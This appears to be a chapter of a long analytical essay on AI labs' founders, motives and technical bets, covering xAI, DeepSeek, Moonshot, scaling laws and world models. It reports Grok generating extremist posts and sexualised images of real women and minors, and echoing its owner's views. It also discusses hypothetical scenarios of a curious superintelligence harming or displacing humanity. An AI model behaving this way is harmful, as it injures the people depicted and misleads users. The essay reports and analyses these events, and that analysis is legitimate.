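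xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without publishing any safety testing. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called this irresponsible. Six weeks after the launch, xAI posted a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits. When a lawyer asked Musk in court about OpenAI's "safety card", he smiled and asked, "Why would it be a card?", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

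The day before the Grok 4 launch, the version of Grok that replies to users on X, Musk's social network, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update that had been live for 16 hours. The update restored old instructions telling Grok not to fear offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts. Within a week of the incident, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

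The explanation is believable but also damning, because a few lines of text were enough to produce the result, and anyone could have tested them beforehand on a sample of real posts. xAI had blamed staff for two earlier changes to Grok's instructions that year. One was an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and the other led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

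The next failure harmed far more people. After xAI made it easy to edit pictures on X, users asked Grok to undress women in photographs. Euronews reports that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised depictions of women in nine days in early 2026, as well as images of minors. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors. xAI first limited image requests on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office said this merely turned making unlawful images into a premium service. About a week later, xAI said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

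Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the images illegal and appalling. On 1 December, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported that the state had sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that staff warnings were ignored. If the state can prove that staff gave those warnings, xAI's own employees had already told it what it learned from the release.

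Mowshowitz writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that xAI's former safety team had left by February 2026. Musk answered that safety teams elsewhere have no power and exist to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI safety is everyone's job. He may be right about some other companies, but an engineer responsible for meeting a release deadline can't easily also be responsible for stopping the release.

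### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Musk's plan for safe AI relies on the AI's values rather than on a safety team. In 2023 he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because it would find a universe with people more interesting than one without them. He preferred this to programming morality into a machine, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. By 2026 he had also given up on human control, which left the AI's values as the only protection. He told Patel it would be foolish to expect people to stay in charge of something vastly more intelligent.

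Musk usually compares people with rocks, and says Earth is more interesting than Mars. Patel objected that a superintelligence would compare people with everything else it could make from the same atoms. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would free up only enough material for a tiny number of extra robots, all much alike, and that the AI would lose whatever it could learn by watching humanity develop.

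This is his best argument, and his own figures support it. Earth receives about half a billionth of the sun's energy, so an AI that took the rest could leave the planet and its people alone and give up very little. But that is true only once the AI has spread through the solar system. Until then, it needs land, factories and electricity on Earth, where people are using them.

A curious AI might also keep humans alive without looking after them. Scott Alexander points out in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or scan everyone once and study the copies. Scientists have built colonies of very happy rats, learned what they wanted to know and gone back to less pleasant experiments.

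Patel pointed out that people try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have given them protected zones. Musk is an optimist, but this comparison is not very reassuring. He added that he would tell Grok not to forget to "expand human consciousness", but if Grok needs to be told, curiosity alone is not enough to make it do so.

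A love of truth also doesn't determine what a mind will do with the truth. Patel mentioned the physicists who made real discoveries for the Nazis and the Soviets. Musk answered that people stuck in a system do their physics within it, which offers little reassurance that a truth-seeking AI wouldn't serve a bad owner. The essay *maximal curiousity is not useful* adds that people mostly want truth because it helps them predict things in the service of some other goal, and Musk's plan doesn't specify one.

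Another problem is how to train a model to be curious. Developers reward behaviour that looks curious and hope the model learns the right idea from it. Alexander imagines a model that explores jungles and icy moons during training but has learned to maximise its knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Musk thinks testing designs against reality will keep models honest, because nobody can fool physics. Patel replied that a model could obey physics perfectly and still lie to people about what it had built. Musk's more practical suggestion was to build tools that trace a model's mistakes to their origin inside the network, which would be just as useful for an AI without curiosity. He credited Anthropic with good work on this.

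Alexander would rather build AI that follows orders, because its owner could then order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. But an obedient superintelligence would give its owner enormous power, which is what Musk feared Page would have. Musk's plan doesn't avoid this problem, since he would be choosing the goal. Users of Grok 4 found that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinion itself and looked for its maker's.

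### SpaceX becomes a landlord

SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI, a deal meant to lead to data centres in space (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*). Musk told staff that within two or three years space would be the cheapest place to run AI, according to Built In's *Is SpaceX's xAI Acquisition a Moonshot or a Bailout?*.

Both answers to that title have some support. Solar panels in orbit can get sunlight almost constantly, and they avoid neighbours' objections to turbines. But Patel put xAI's annual revenue at a reported $1 billion, against $20 billion at OpenAI and $10 billion at Anthropic, so it needed a richer parent company. The engineering is also daunting, since putting 100 gigawatts of AI into orbit in a year would take about 10,000 Starship launches, slightly more than one an hour. In November the US regulator approved up to a million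 AI data centre satellites. MadRobot's *SpaceX wins US approval to launch 1 million AI data centre satellites* (2026) gives 2033 as the date for having one in orbit and 2040 for all of them, much later than Musk's forecast.

Musk founded xAI with eleven others. Six had left by mid-February 2026, and news reports in March said the last had gone. People leave start-ups for many reasons, and some of the co-founders were very rich by then, but losing all of them within three years is unusual even in the AI industry.

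In May SpaceX leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The site had more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), and Anthropic badly needed them because demand for Claude had far exceeded its plans. Musk had mocked the company as "Misanthropic" three months earlier. Tom's Hardware reported that he now said he had spent time with its senior staff and that "No one set off my evil detector". He added that SpaceXAI, as he now called the business, had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

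Musk also claimed the right to reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the formal announcement contained no such condition. Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

Musk started xAI because he didn't trust the other labs, but he was now renting Anthropic the machines he had built to beat it. He may really have changed his mind about Anthropic, but he did so when he had a spare data centre and Anthropic urgently needed one. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, Musk judges success in AI by revenue per chip, and by that measure SpaceX may do best by helping its rivals win.

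### Musk against OpenAI

The lease came in the middle of the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, which accused them of abandoning the non-profit he helped to found. In April he testified in Oakland that the people building AGI should be free of any need to make money from it, but he then had to acknowledge that xAI is for-profit. "For profit companies can be socially beneficial," he said, according to Dawn.

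xAI had begun as a Nevada benefit corporation, with a registered purpose of advancing scientific discovery and "understanding of the universe". The Future of Life Institute still listed it as one in July 2025, and noted that Nevada lets the state's attorney general sue such a company for drifting from its mission. CNBC reported a month later that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for giving up its own mission.

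OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had been happy with a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to control it. Emails from 2017, made public through the dispute, support this argument. In September of that year, Sutskever wrote to Musk that the structure under discussion gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Axios' *The death of AI idealism* quotes the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, as remarking that a number of people probably don't want the future of humanity in Musk's hands.

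The verdict didn't settle any of this. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors never reached OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself tried to hire its staff for a rival.

The emails are better evidence of motive than Musk's testimony because both sides wrote them before the lawsuit. They don't show that his fear of AI was fake, but we would expect someone who feared only AI itself to run a cautious lab, and xAI has rarely been cautious. A fear of someone else controlling AI is consistent with his bid for DeepMind, his demands in 2017 and the 122-day data center build in Memphis.

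## Open release at the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said little about who should control AI, the question over which Musk fell out with Page and then Altman. In two long interviews, in May 2023 and July 2024, he explained why he wanted to build AGI and why he gave his models away. DeepSeek became world-famous only in January 2025, so the interviews are fairly good evidence of what he believed before he had gained much from openness.

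### Curiosity before products

In the earlier interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), Liang said that DeepSeek would do research and leave applications to others. He put this down to curiosity. He suspected that human thinking might essentially be a language process, so that human-like AI could emerge from language models, and he wanted to find out if he was right. Asked for a commercial reason, he said he probably couldn't find one, because basic research earns little. He also hoped that even small developers could use large models cheaply, so that a few companies would not monopolise them.

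ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates the 2024 interview, in which Liang argued that Chinese companies had made money for thirty years from technology that other people invented, and that it was time to contribute. He thought the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality, rather than the year or two that people often cited, and that China would always be a follower unless this changed.

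He also thought secrecy was of little use, because closed models give only a temporary advantage and even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. The lasting advantage is a team that keeps having ideas. Researchers enjoy seeing other people build on their work, so publishing helps to attract and keep them, and he said DeepSeek lost nothing by it. He promised not to switch to closed models.

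Publishing has probably put DeepSeek at some disadvantage since then. In 2025 the Beijing start-up Moonshot adapted an architecture published by DeepSeek for its Kimi K2 model. In late October 2026 Moonshot's newest model scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's index, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 32 and came 14th, according to Huxiu. Flash is DeepSeek's cheaper line, though, and the company's flagship was about six months old. Liang could answer that Moonshot would have found a good design a little later anyway.

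### A trading firm's money

Liang could put research first because he was already rich. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, managed more than 100 billion yuan by 2021. That year it spent a billion yuan, roughly $150 million, on a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips, before ChatGPT was released and before the US restricted sales of such chips to China. He told Yu that trading alone would have needed only a few chips, and compared the purchase to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and wants to play. High-Flyer did use AI to trade, so the cluster had some commercial purpose, but buying it is still better evidence of Liang's interest in AI than anything he said.

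In 2023 Liang approached venture capitalists and found that they wanted products quickly so that they could sell their shares at a profit. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek instead. With no outside investors to question why DeepSeek published methods that competitors would copy, Liang could act on his beliefs under less market pressure than Altman or Amodei. DeepSeek's early choices therefore show fairly clearly what he wanted, although he may have wanted prestige as well as knowledge.

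### Papers, licences and prices

In May 2024 DeepSeek charged one yuan, about 14 cents, for its V2 model to process a million tokens. That was about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their prices. Liang said V2 was cheap to run, the price still left a small profit, and he hadn't set out to take anyone's users.

DeepSeek published R1, the model that made it famous, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it. DeepSeek also explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs, a practice Meta restricts for Muse Spark Open.

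DeepSeek's papers are also unusually detailed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, from December 2024, explains how the company built V3, the 671-billion-parameter model that R1 is built on, and how much computing the training took. It measures the computing in GPU hours, each equal to one chip running for one hour, and uses an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

| Stage of training | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
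|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending how much text the model can take in at once | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which teaches it to answer well | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $5.6 million covers only the final training run of V3, though many people took it for the cost of developing V3, or even R1. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report excludes earlier research and trial experiments on designs, methods and data from the total. The figure also leaves out salaries, the cost of acquiring data, and R1's additional training.

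The V3 figure is also not what DeepSeek paid for its chips. The run used 2,048 of them, but the chip analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 of the same generation, ChinaTalk reported. High-Flyer's 2021 cluster alone had cost over 25 times as much as the V3 run. Liang had explained the difference in 2023, when he said that copying a model takes only a few training runs, while research takes many experiments and costs far more. The V3 figure still shows impressive efficiency, but it is a poor guide to the cost of starting a lab like DeepSeek.

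### Yang Zhilin changes course

Yang Zhilin studied at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon and worked at Google Brain and Meta AI before founding Moonshot in 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. He raised money from Alibaba, Tencent and others, and kept the models behind his Kimi chatbot closed.

In early 2024 he defended that choice to Tencent News. He argued that closed labs would win because they attract talent and capital, and because outside contributors usually lack the computing power to test their ideas. In his view, a company with a leading model would probably be unwise to open it, while labs that had fallen behind were more likely to do so because their models had little value if kept closed.

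On 20 January 2025 Moonshot and DeepSeek both announced models that reason step by step before they answer. Moonshot published a paper about its model, k1.5, but did not release the weights. DeepSeek released R1's weights and got nearly all the attention. That July, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2, which had a trillion parameters. One of its engineers wrote that the first reason for the release was reputation, since far fewer people would have discussed a closed K2. Volunteers had also adapted the model to other hardware within a day. The engineer also thought publishing weights forced the company to build better models, because outsiders could check its claims.

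These are all sensible reasons, and Yang may sincerely have changed his mind. But he had predicted in 2024 that labs in Moonshot's position would open their models, and Moonshot opened its own six months after a competitor had shown how well that could work.

### Kimi K3 and Washington

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. Its Kimi site places the model in the "3T class", meaning roughly three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model that size takes up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so its openness helps companies with servers much more than people with laptops.

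Kimi K3 topped coding leaderboards within a day, according to *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"* (Constantin, 2026). David Sacks took the model's success as a warning against regulating American labs. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus questioned why American companies were spending a trillion dollars when Chinese ones had spent so much less.

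Officials also revived the idea of restricting Chinese open models. Parts of the administration had already tried to impose de facto bans, according to an Axios report summarised in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). By then American companies were adopting these models because they were cheap and nearly as good as American ones. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argued that a ban would handicap American researchers while everyone else went on using the models. It also noted that Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agent had relied partly on GLM 5.2, an open model from the Beijing company Zhipu.

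On 23 October, Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of the same model with much more post-training. It cost half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported that only Opus 5.5 scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index. The index changed a few days later, to Kimi's disadvantage. Moonshot was the only source of the model for 12 days, until it published the weights on 4 November.

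*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot also removed hacking material from the training data before it released the weights. That is a sensible precaution, because Moonshot can't take the weights back once they are public. But a model that is very good at programming will probably keep much of what it needs to find flaws in code, and users can train it further on hacking examples.

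### The distillation accusations

White House officials said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model, according to an AFP report in Asharq Al-Awsat, *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused Moonshot of breaking export controls by using Nvidia chips. By late July neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed the chip claim.

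Anthropic had made a more specific accusation in February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek and 3.4 million to Moonshot.

These numbers are hard to interpret. If each exchange produced 5,000 tokens, DeepSeek would have collected 750 million, or about 0.005% of the text it used to pretrain V3. Moonshot's alleged total was more than 20 times larger. Even a small number of good worked examples can matter a lot in post-training, where labs teach a model to reason and use tools.

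DeepSeek answered a similar charge about R1 when the journal Nature published the paper on the model in September 2025. The company said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages in its training data contained some text written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, since any lab that trains on recent web pages will pick up such text. But it doesn't address Anthropic's allegation of deliberate collection through fake accounts. Others, including the signatories of the July letter on open weights, have defended the practice itself.

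If the accusations are true, an American company first spent a great deal to produce some of what these labs give away, which would fit poorly with Liang's complaint about imitation. DeepSeek's research would still be more than a copy, because DeepSeek designed and published methods that other labs then adopted.

### Other reasons to be open

A Chinese lab could have chosen open weights without sharing any of Liang's beliefs. American export controls limit how many advanced chips it can buy, and so how many customers it can serve. If it publishes the weights, foreign companies can run the model on their own chips. DeepSeek is evidently short of capacity, since it charges twice as much at busy times. But it has published weights since its first models in November 2023, when few people wanted to use them.

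Chinese businesses have also been reluctant to pay much for software, and many labs compete for those that will. In a transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, Liang reportedly said that China had far too many companies building models and that none would make windfall profits. A lab in that market gives up little income by releasing its model openly. It can still sell access to customers who don't want to run the model themselves. DeepSeek makes most of its money from business customers, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

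Foreign customers also worry about sending data to China. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over data protection, and Australia soon banned it from government devices. A company that won't send its documents to a server in China may still run a Chinese model on its own servers, as Mistral's former customer did. This gives a Chinese lab more reason than an American one to open its models, though it earns nothing directly from such users.

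The Chinese government has also encouraged open models, notably in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. By then DeepSeek had been publishing weights for nearly two years, so the plan can't explain why the company started, though it might make stopping harder.

These pressures already existed, to varying degrees, when Moonshot chose to keep its models closed. ByteDance, which had a huge consumer business to protect, still kept its strongest models closed in 2025. Circumstances meant that a Chinese start-up had little to lose by releasing its models openly, but Liang's beliefs best explain why DeepSeek chose to do so early and stuck with it. DeepSeek's success is enough to explain Moonshot's later move to open release.

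### Outside investors arrive

In 2024 Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem. In April 2026 the company started raising money, reportedly because it was "spooked" by Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Information. The round closed in June at just over 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, Tencent 10 billion and a state AI fund one billion, according to Sinocism (2026).

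A second round had raised at least another 100 billion yuan by November. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) calculated that Liang still owned about 67%. The new investors, including the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom, hold their shares through a partnership he controls, so they can profit from DeepSeek but not direct it.

The company has since become more commercial. In November it began charging developers separately for tools such as web search, and Zhipu now undercuts it on price. But it has kept publishing its work. In October it released the software that runs its models for customers, and Liang has promised investors that it will keep developing open models, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. So far the need for money has changed DeepSeek's pricing without reducing what it releases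 for free. DeepSeek plans to list its shares in 2027, after which public shareholders may ask why competitors get its work for free.

Outsiders have much less evidence about these labs than about OpenAI, whose founders' private emails came out in court. Liang has not confirmed the transcript of the investor meeting, and Bloomberg couldn't verify it. The leak reportedly annoyed him enough that he suspended the second round for a time, which suggests at least part of the transcript is genuine. In it, he says the government "won't give me a single cent", though the state fund invested weeks later. He may only have meant that nobody would rescue DeepSeek if it failed.

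Outsiders can't tell what officials have privately asked of the two companies, how many restricted chips the companies own, or how much they learned from Claude. A stock-market prospectus should show DeepSeek's finances, but it won't show whether Liang would have kept publishing if Beijing had objected.

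## Technical bets on the route to AGI

For about ten years, different beliefs about what intelligence needs led the labs to take different technical approaches. Liang Wenfeng built language models and suspected that human thinking might essentially be a language process, a view Yann LeCun was sure was wrong when he left Meta to build a different kind of AI. Demis Hassabis thought a mind had to learn by acting, while a small group at OpenAI thought a network's size mattered much more than its design.

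### Scale

OpenAI bet on the scaling hypothesis, the belief that present methods will reach AGI with more computation, data and parameters. Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT in 2018, held this belief early, as did Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Sutskever told Amodei that the models "just want to learn". Amodei has said that he first noticed the effect of scale in 2014 at the Chinese company Baidu, where speech recognition kept improving as he gave larger networks more recordings.

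Sutskever has defended next-token prediction as a route to intelligence with the example of a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the murderer. A reader who can predict the name has probably understood the plot, and Sutskever thinks the same is true of a network that can predict it.

Researchers measure these predictions with a number called loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. For example, they show a model the words "I really like" and check what probability it gave to "chocolate", the word that came next in the text. They repeat this for every token in the text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

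Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that if a lab divides its computation well between model size and training text, the loss follows a simple equation:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training computation and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. A model's loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.67, raising the probability it typically gives to the correct token from about 5% to 7%.

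The relation held over a hundred-million-fold range of computation. A transformer's shape barely affected its loss. One with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, which suggested that labs would gain little from rearranging the same parts.

The equation gave anyone who believed it two reasons to raise enormous sums. First, it made progress predictable. A lab could train small models and use the results to tell investors roughly what loss a far more expensive model would reach. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. Second, the equation implied that progress would be very expensive, since halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computation.

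OpenAI's leaders believed in scale before they had an equation relating it to performance. They set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, saying they would need to invest billions of dollars, and Microsoft invested its first $1 billion that July, six months before "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" appeared with the equation. Four of the paper's authors, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who had guided the project, later helped found Anthropic, so the two companies began with the same bet on scale.

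### How Chinchilla changed the recipe

Kaplan's team also advised putting most of any additional computation into bigger models rather than more text. By their formula, a developer with 100 times the computation should train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

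At DeepMind, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded, unlike Kaplan's team, that a lab that doubles the size of its model should also double the amount of training text. With 100 times the computation, a lab should therefore train a model 10 times larger on 10 times as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan's team went wrong by extrapolating from the early stages of training, which made large models trained briefly look better than they are.

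DeepMind's rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 5 × 10^23 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same number of operations could train a model with about 65 billion parameters, close to Chinchilla's actual size, on 1.3 trillion tokens.

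The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model. A company with millions of users saves money by training a smaller model for much longer. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 100 times as many as under the rule.

Language models have improved through better training text as well as more of it. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models tested were tiny compared with frontier models, so the ratio may differ at a large lab, but the result suggests that scaling involves more than buying chips.

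### Learning by trial and error

DeepMind's early bet was reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more. A good move may not earn a reward until much later, so many programs predict at every step how many points they will still earn. Suppose a program predicts 10 more points, then makes a move, scores 1 point and reaches a position from which it predicts another 12. That total of 13 is 3 more than it first predicted, so it raises its estimate for the first position and becomes more likely to repeat the move.

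This appealed to Hassabis partly because brains seem to do something similar. In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine cells in monkeys fired when the animals got unexpected juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead, and they went quiet if the juice didn't arrive. Their firing behaved much like the 3-point error in the example.

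Hassabis had studied the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to form memories. DeepMind's program for Atari games stored past moments and trained on them again in random order, which its researchers compared to the way the hippocampus replays experiences. By 2015 the program could learn 49 games from the screen and the score. Two years later, AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and beat the strongest existing programs.

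OpenAI worked on games too, and its team of programs beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. But it was also pursuing language models, and DeepMind was slower to see their potential. Games provided unlimited practice and an exact score, and nobody had a comparable way to score a paragraph. Shane Legg also defined intelligence in terms of agents achieving goals in environments, and a program that only continues text did not look much like such an agent. DeepMind's low regard for engineering contributed to the delay.

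DeepMind underestimated scaling around 2019, and lack of money can't explain why. Google had far more computing power than OpenAI, and its researchers had helped invent the transformer, so if resources alone had determined what labs built, DeepMind would have trained the giant language models first. It published Gopher in December 2021, a year and a half after OpenAI published GPT-3. Google did divide its chips among many teams and had a search business to protect, but this is still one of the clearer cases where researchers' beliefs about intelligence affected what a lab built.

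### World models

LeCun thinks DeepMind and OpenAI both bet on the wrong approaches. He argues that reinforcement learning needs too many attempts and that text leaves out most of what people know. In a 2022 interview, he gave the example that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it. He thought this was so obvious that nobody had written it down, and he predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text.

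LeCun also estimates that a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models of early 2024 were trained on. Much of this visual data is redundant, since one moment looks almost exactly like the next, but LeCun argues that the redundancy is what makes the world's structure learnable.

He also argues that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. If each token has one chance in 1,000 of sending an answer permanently off course, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on course about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never does. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that a model can't notice and correct its mistakes.

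LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next and how an action would change it. Predicting every pixel of a video would be hopeless, because nobody can say how each leaf on a tree will move. He instead proposes a network that turns the scene into an abstract state, a list of numbers that might record a car's position and speed but ignore the leaves. A second network predicts the next abstract state, and training reduces the difference between that prediction and the state the first network produces from the actual next scene.

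Such a system can easily make perfect but useless predictions by describing every scene with the same numbers, so its designers have to add something that keeps the descriptions informative. Once it works, the system can plan by predicting the results of several series of actions and choosing the series whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

Meta's best evidence was V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025. The model learned from more than a million hours of video, then from 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta reported that robot arms using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar surroundings 65% to 80% of the time. That result is impressive for so little robot data, but still far from general intelligence.

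LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI, to develop world models. AMI raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the company was starting with fundamental research and might need years to reach commercial applications.

LeCun had argued publicly for this approach since at least 2022, while Meta was spending heavily on language models, so he did not invent the belief to raise money. The belief had little effect on Meta, which built Llama even though LeCun, its chief AI scientist, thought language models were a dead end.

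### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever, who had done as much as almost anyone to establish the value of scaling, came to doubt that it was enough on its own. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. The founders wanted to protect their work from the commercial pressure at OpenAI, where a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users needs constant work.

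Investors put in about $3 billion, the last of it in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. That November, Sutskever argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the money went further than it seemed, because larger labs use much of their computing power to serve customers. He refused Meta's offer to buy the company, though Meta hired Gross.

In the same interview, Sutskever divided the recent history of AI into an age of research up to 2020 and an age of scaling since then. He thought the field now had to return to research, with much bigger computers. He said that models generalised dramatically worse than people, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

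He had also become less certain about skipping products. He thought superintelligence might take longer than he had expected, and he now saw value in letting people use powerful AI, because they find it hard to imagine a system they haven't used. Even if the company went straight to superintelligence, he said, the company would still release it gradually. This brought him closer to Altman's case for iterative deployment, which his company had seemed to reject. By then Safe Superintelligence had not released a model, so outsiders had no way to judge its research.

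### Automating AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic also hope that AI will find whatever current methods lack. In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but admitted that it might totally fail.

The first date has passed, but Altman had not said what an intern must be able to do. By August, the agents that OpenAI's researchers were using already worked at least as many hours as an intern. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, thinks a burst of discoveries in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

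Anthropic emphasised coding, which suits reinforcement learning because a computer can run a program and check the result. Businesses also pay well for coding, and Anthropic's own researchers can use each improvement the same day. It is therefore impossible to tell whether Anthropic chose coding to make money or to speed up its research.

Anthropic says its contributors now merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a note published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Thomas Kwa analyses this figure and argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have probably made individual researchers more than twice as productive. The effect is smaller than eightfold because research needs more than code. Some of the code may also be poor. METR found in another note that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes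 that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

In early November METR published a fuller assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took it as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought. He was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Better AI provides more research labour, which produces still better AI, but each new idea may also be harder to find than the last. If ideas get harder to find quickly enough, doubling the labour gives only a temporary boost.

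The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's faster progress may come from reinforcement learning rather than coding agents. The argument uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was late in getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning. If coding agents were now adding a large second boost, OpenAI's progress should have sped up twice.

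### One recipe, with variations

By 2026 the leading labs all used much the same method. They pretrained a large model on text, code and images, then trained it with reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a computer can check. For example, the model attempts a maths problem many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the reasoning that led to correct answers. Finally, the labs put the model in a harness, software that gives it tools and carries out its actions, so that it could work as an agent.

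OpenAI showed with its o1 model in September 2024 how well language models could learn by trial and error, and DeepSeek published a version of the method four months later. The method combines OpenAI's early bet on training models on text with DeepMind's bet on trial and error. DeepMind had been right that trial and error is powerful, but it worked best in a model already trained on much of the internet.

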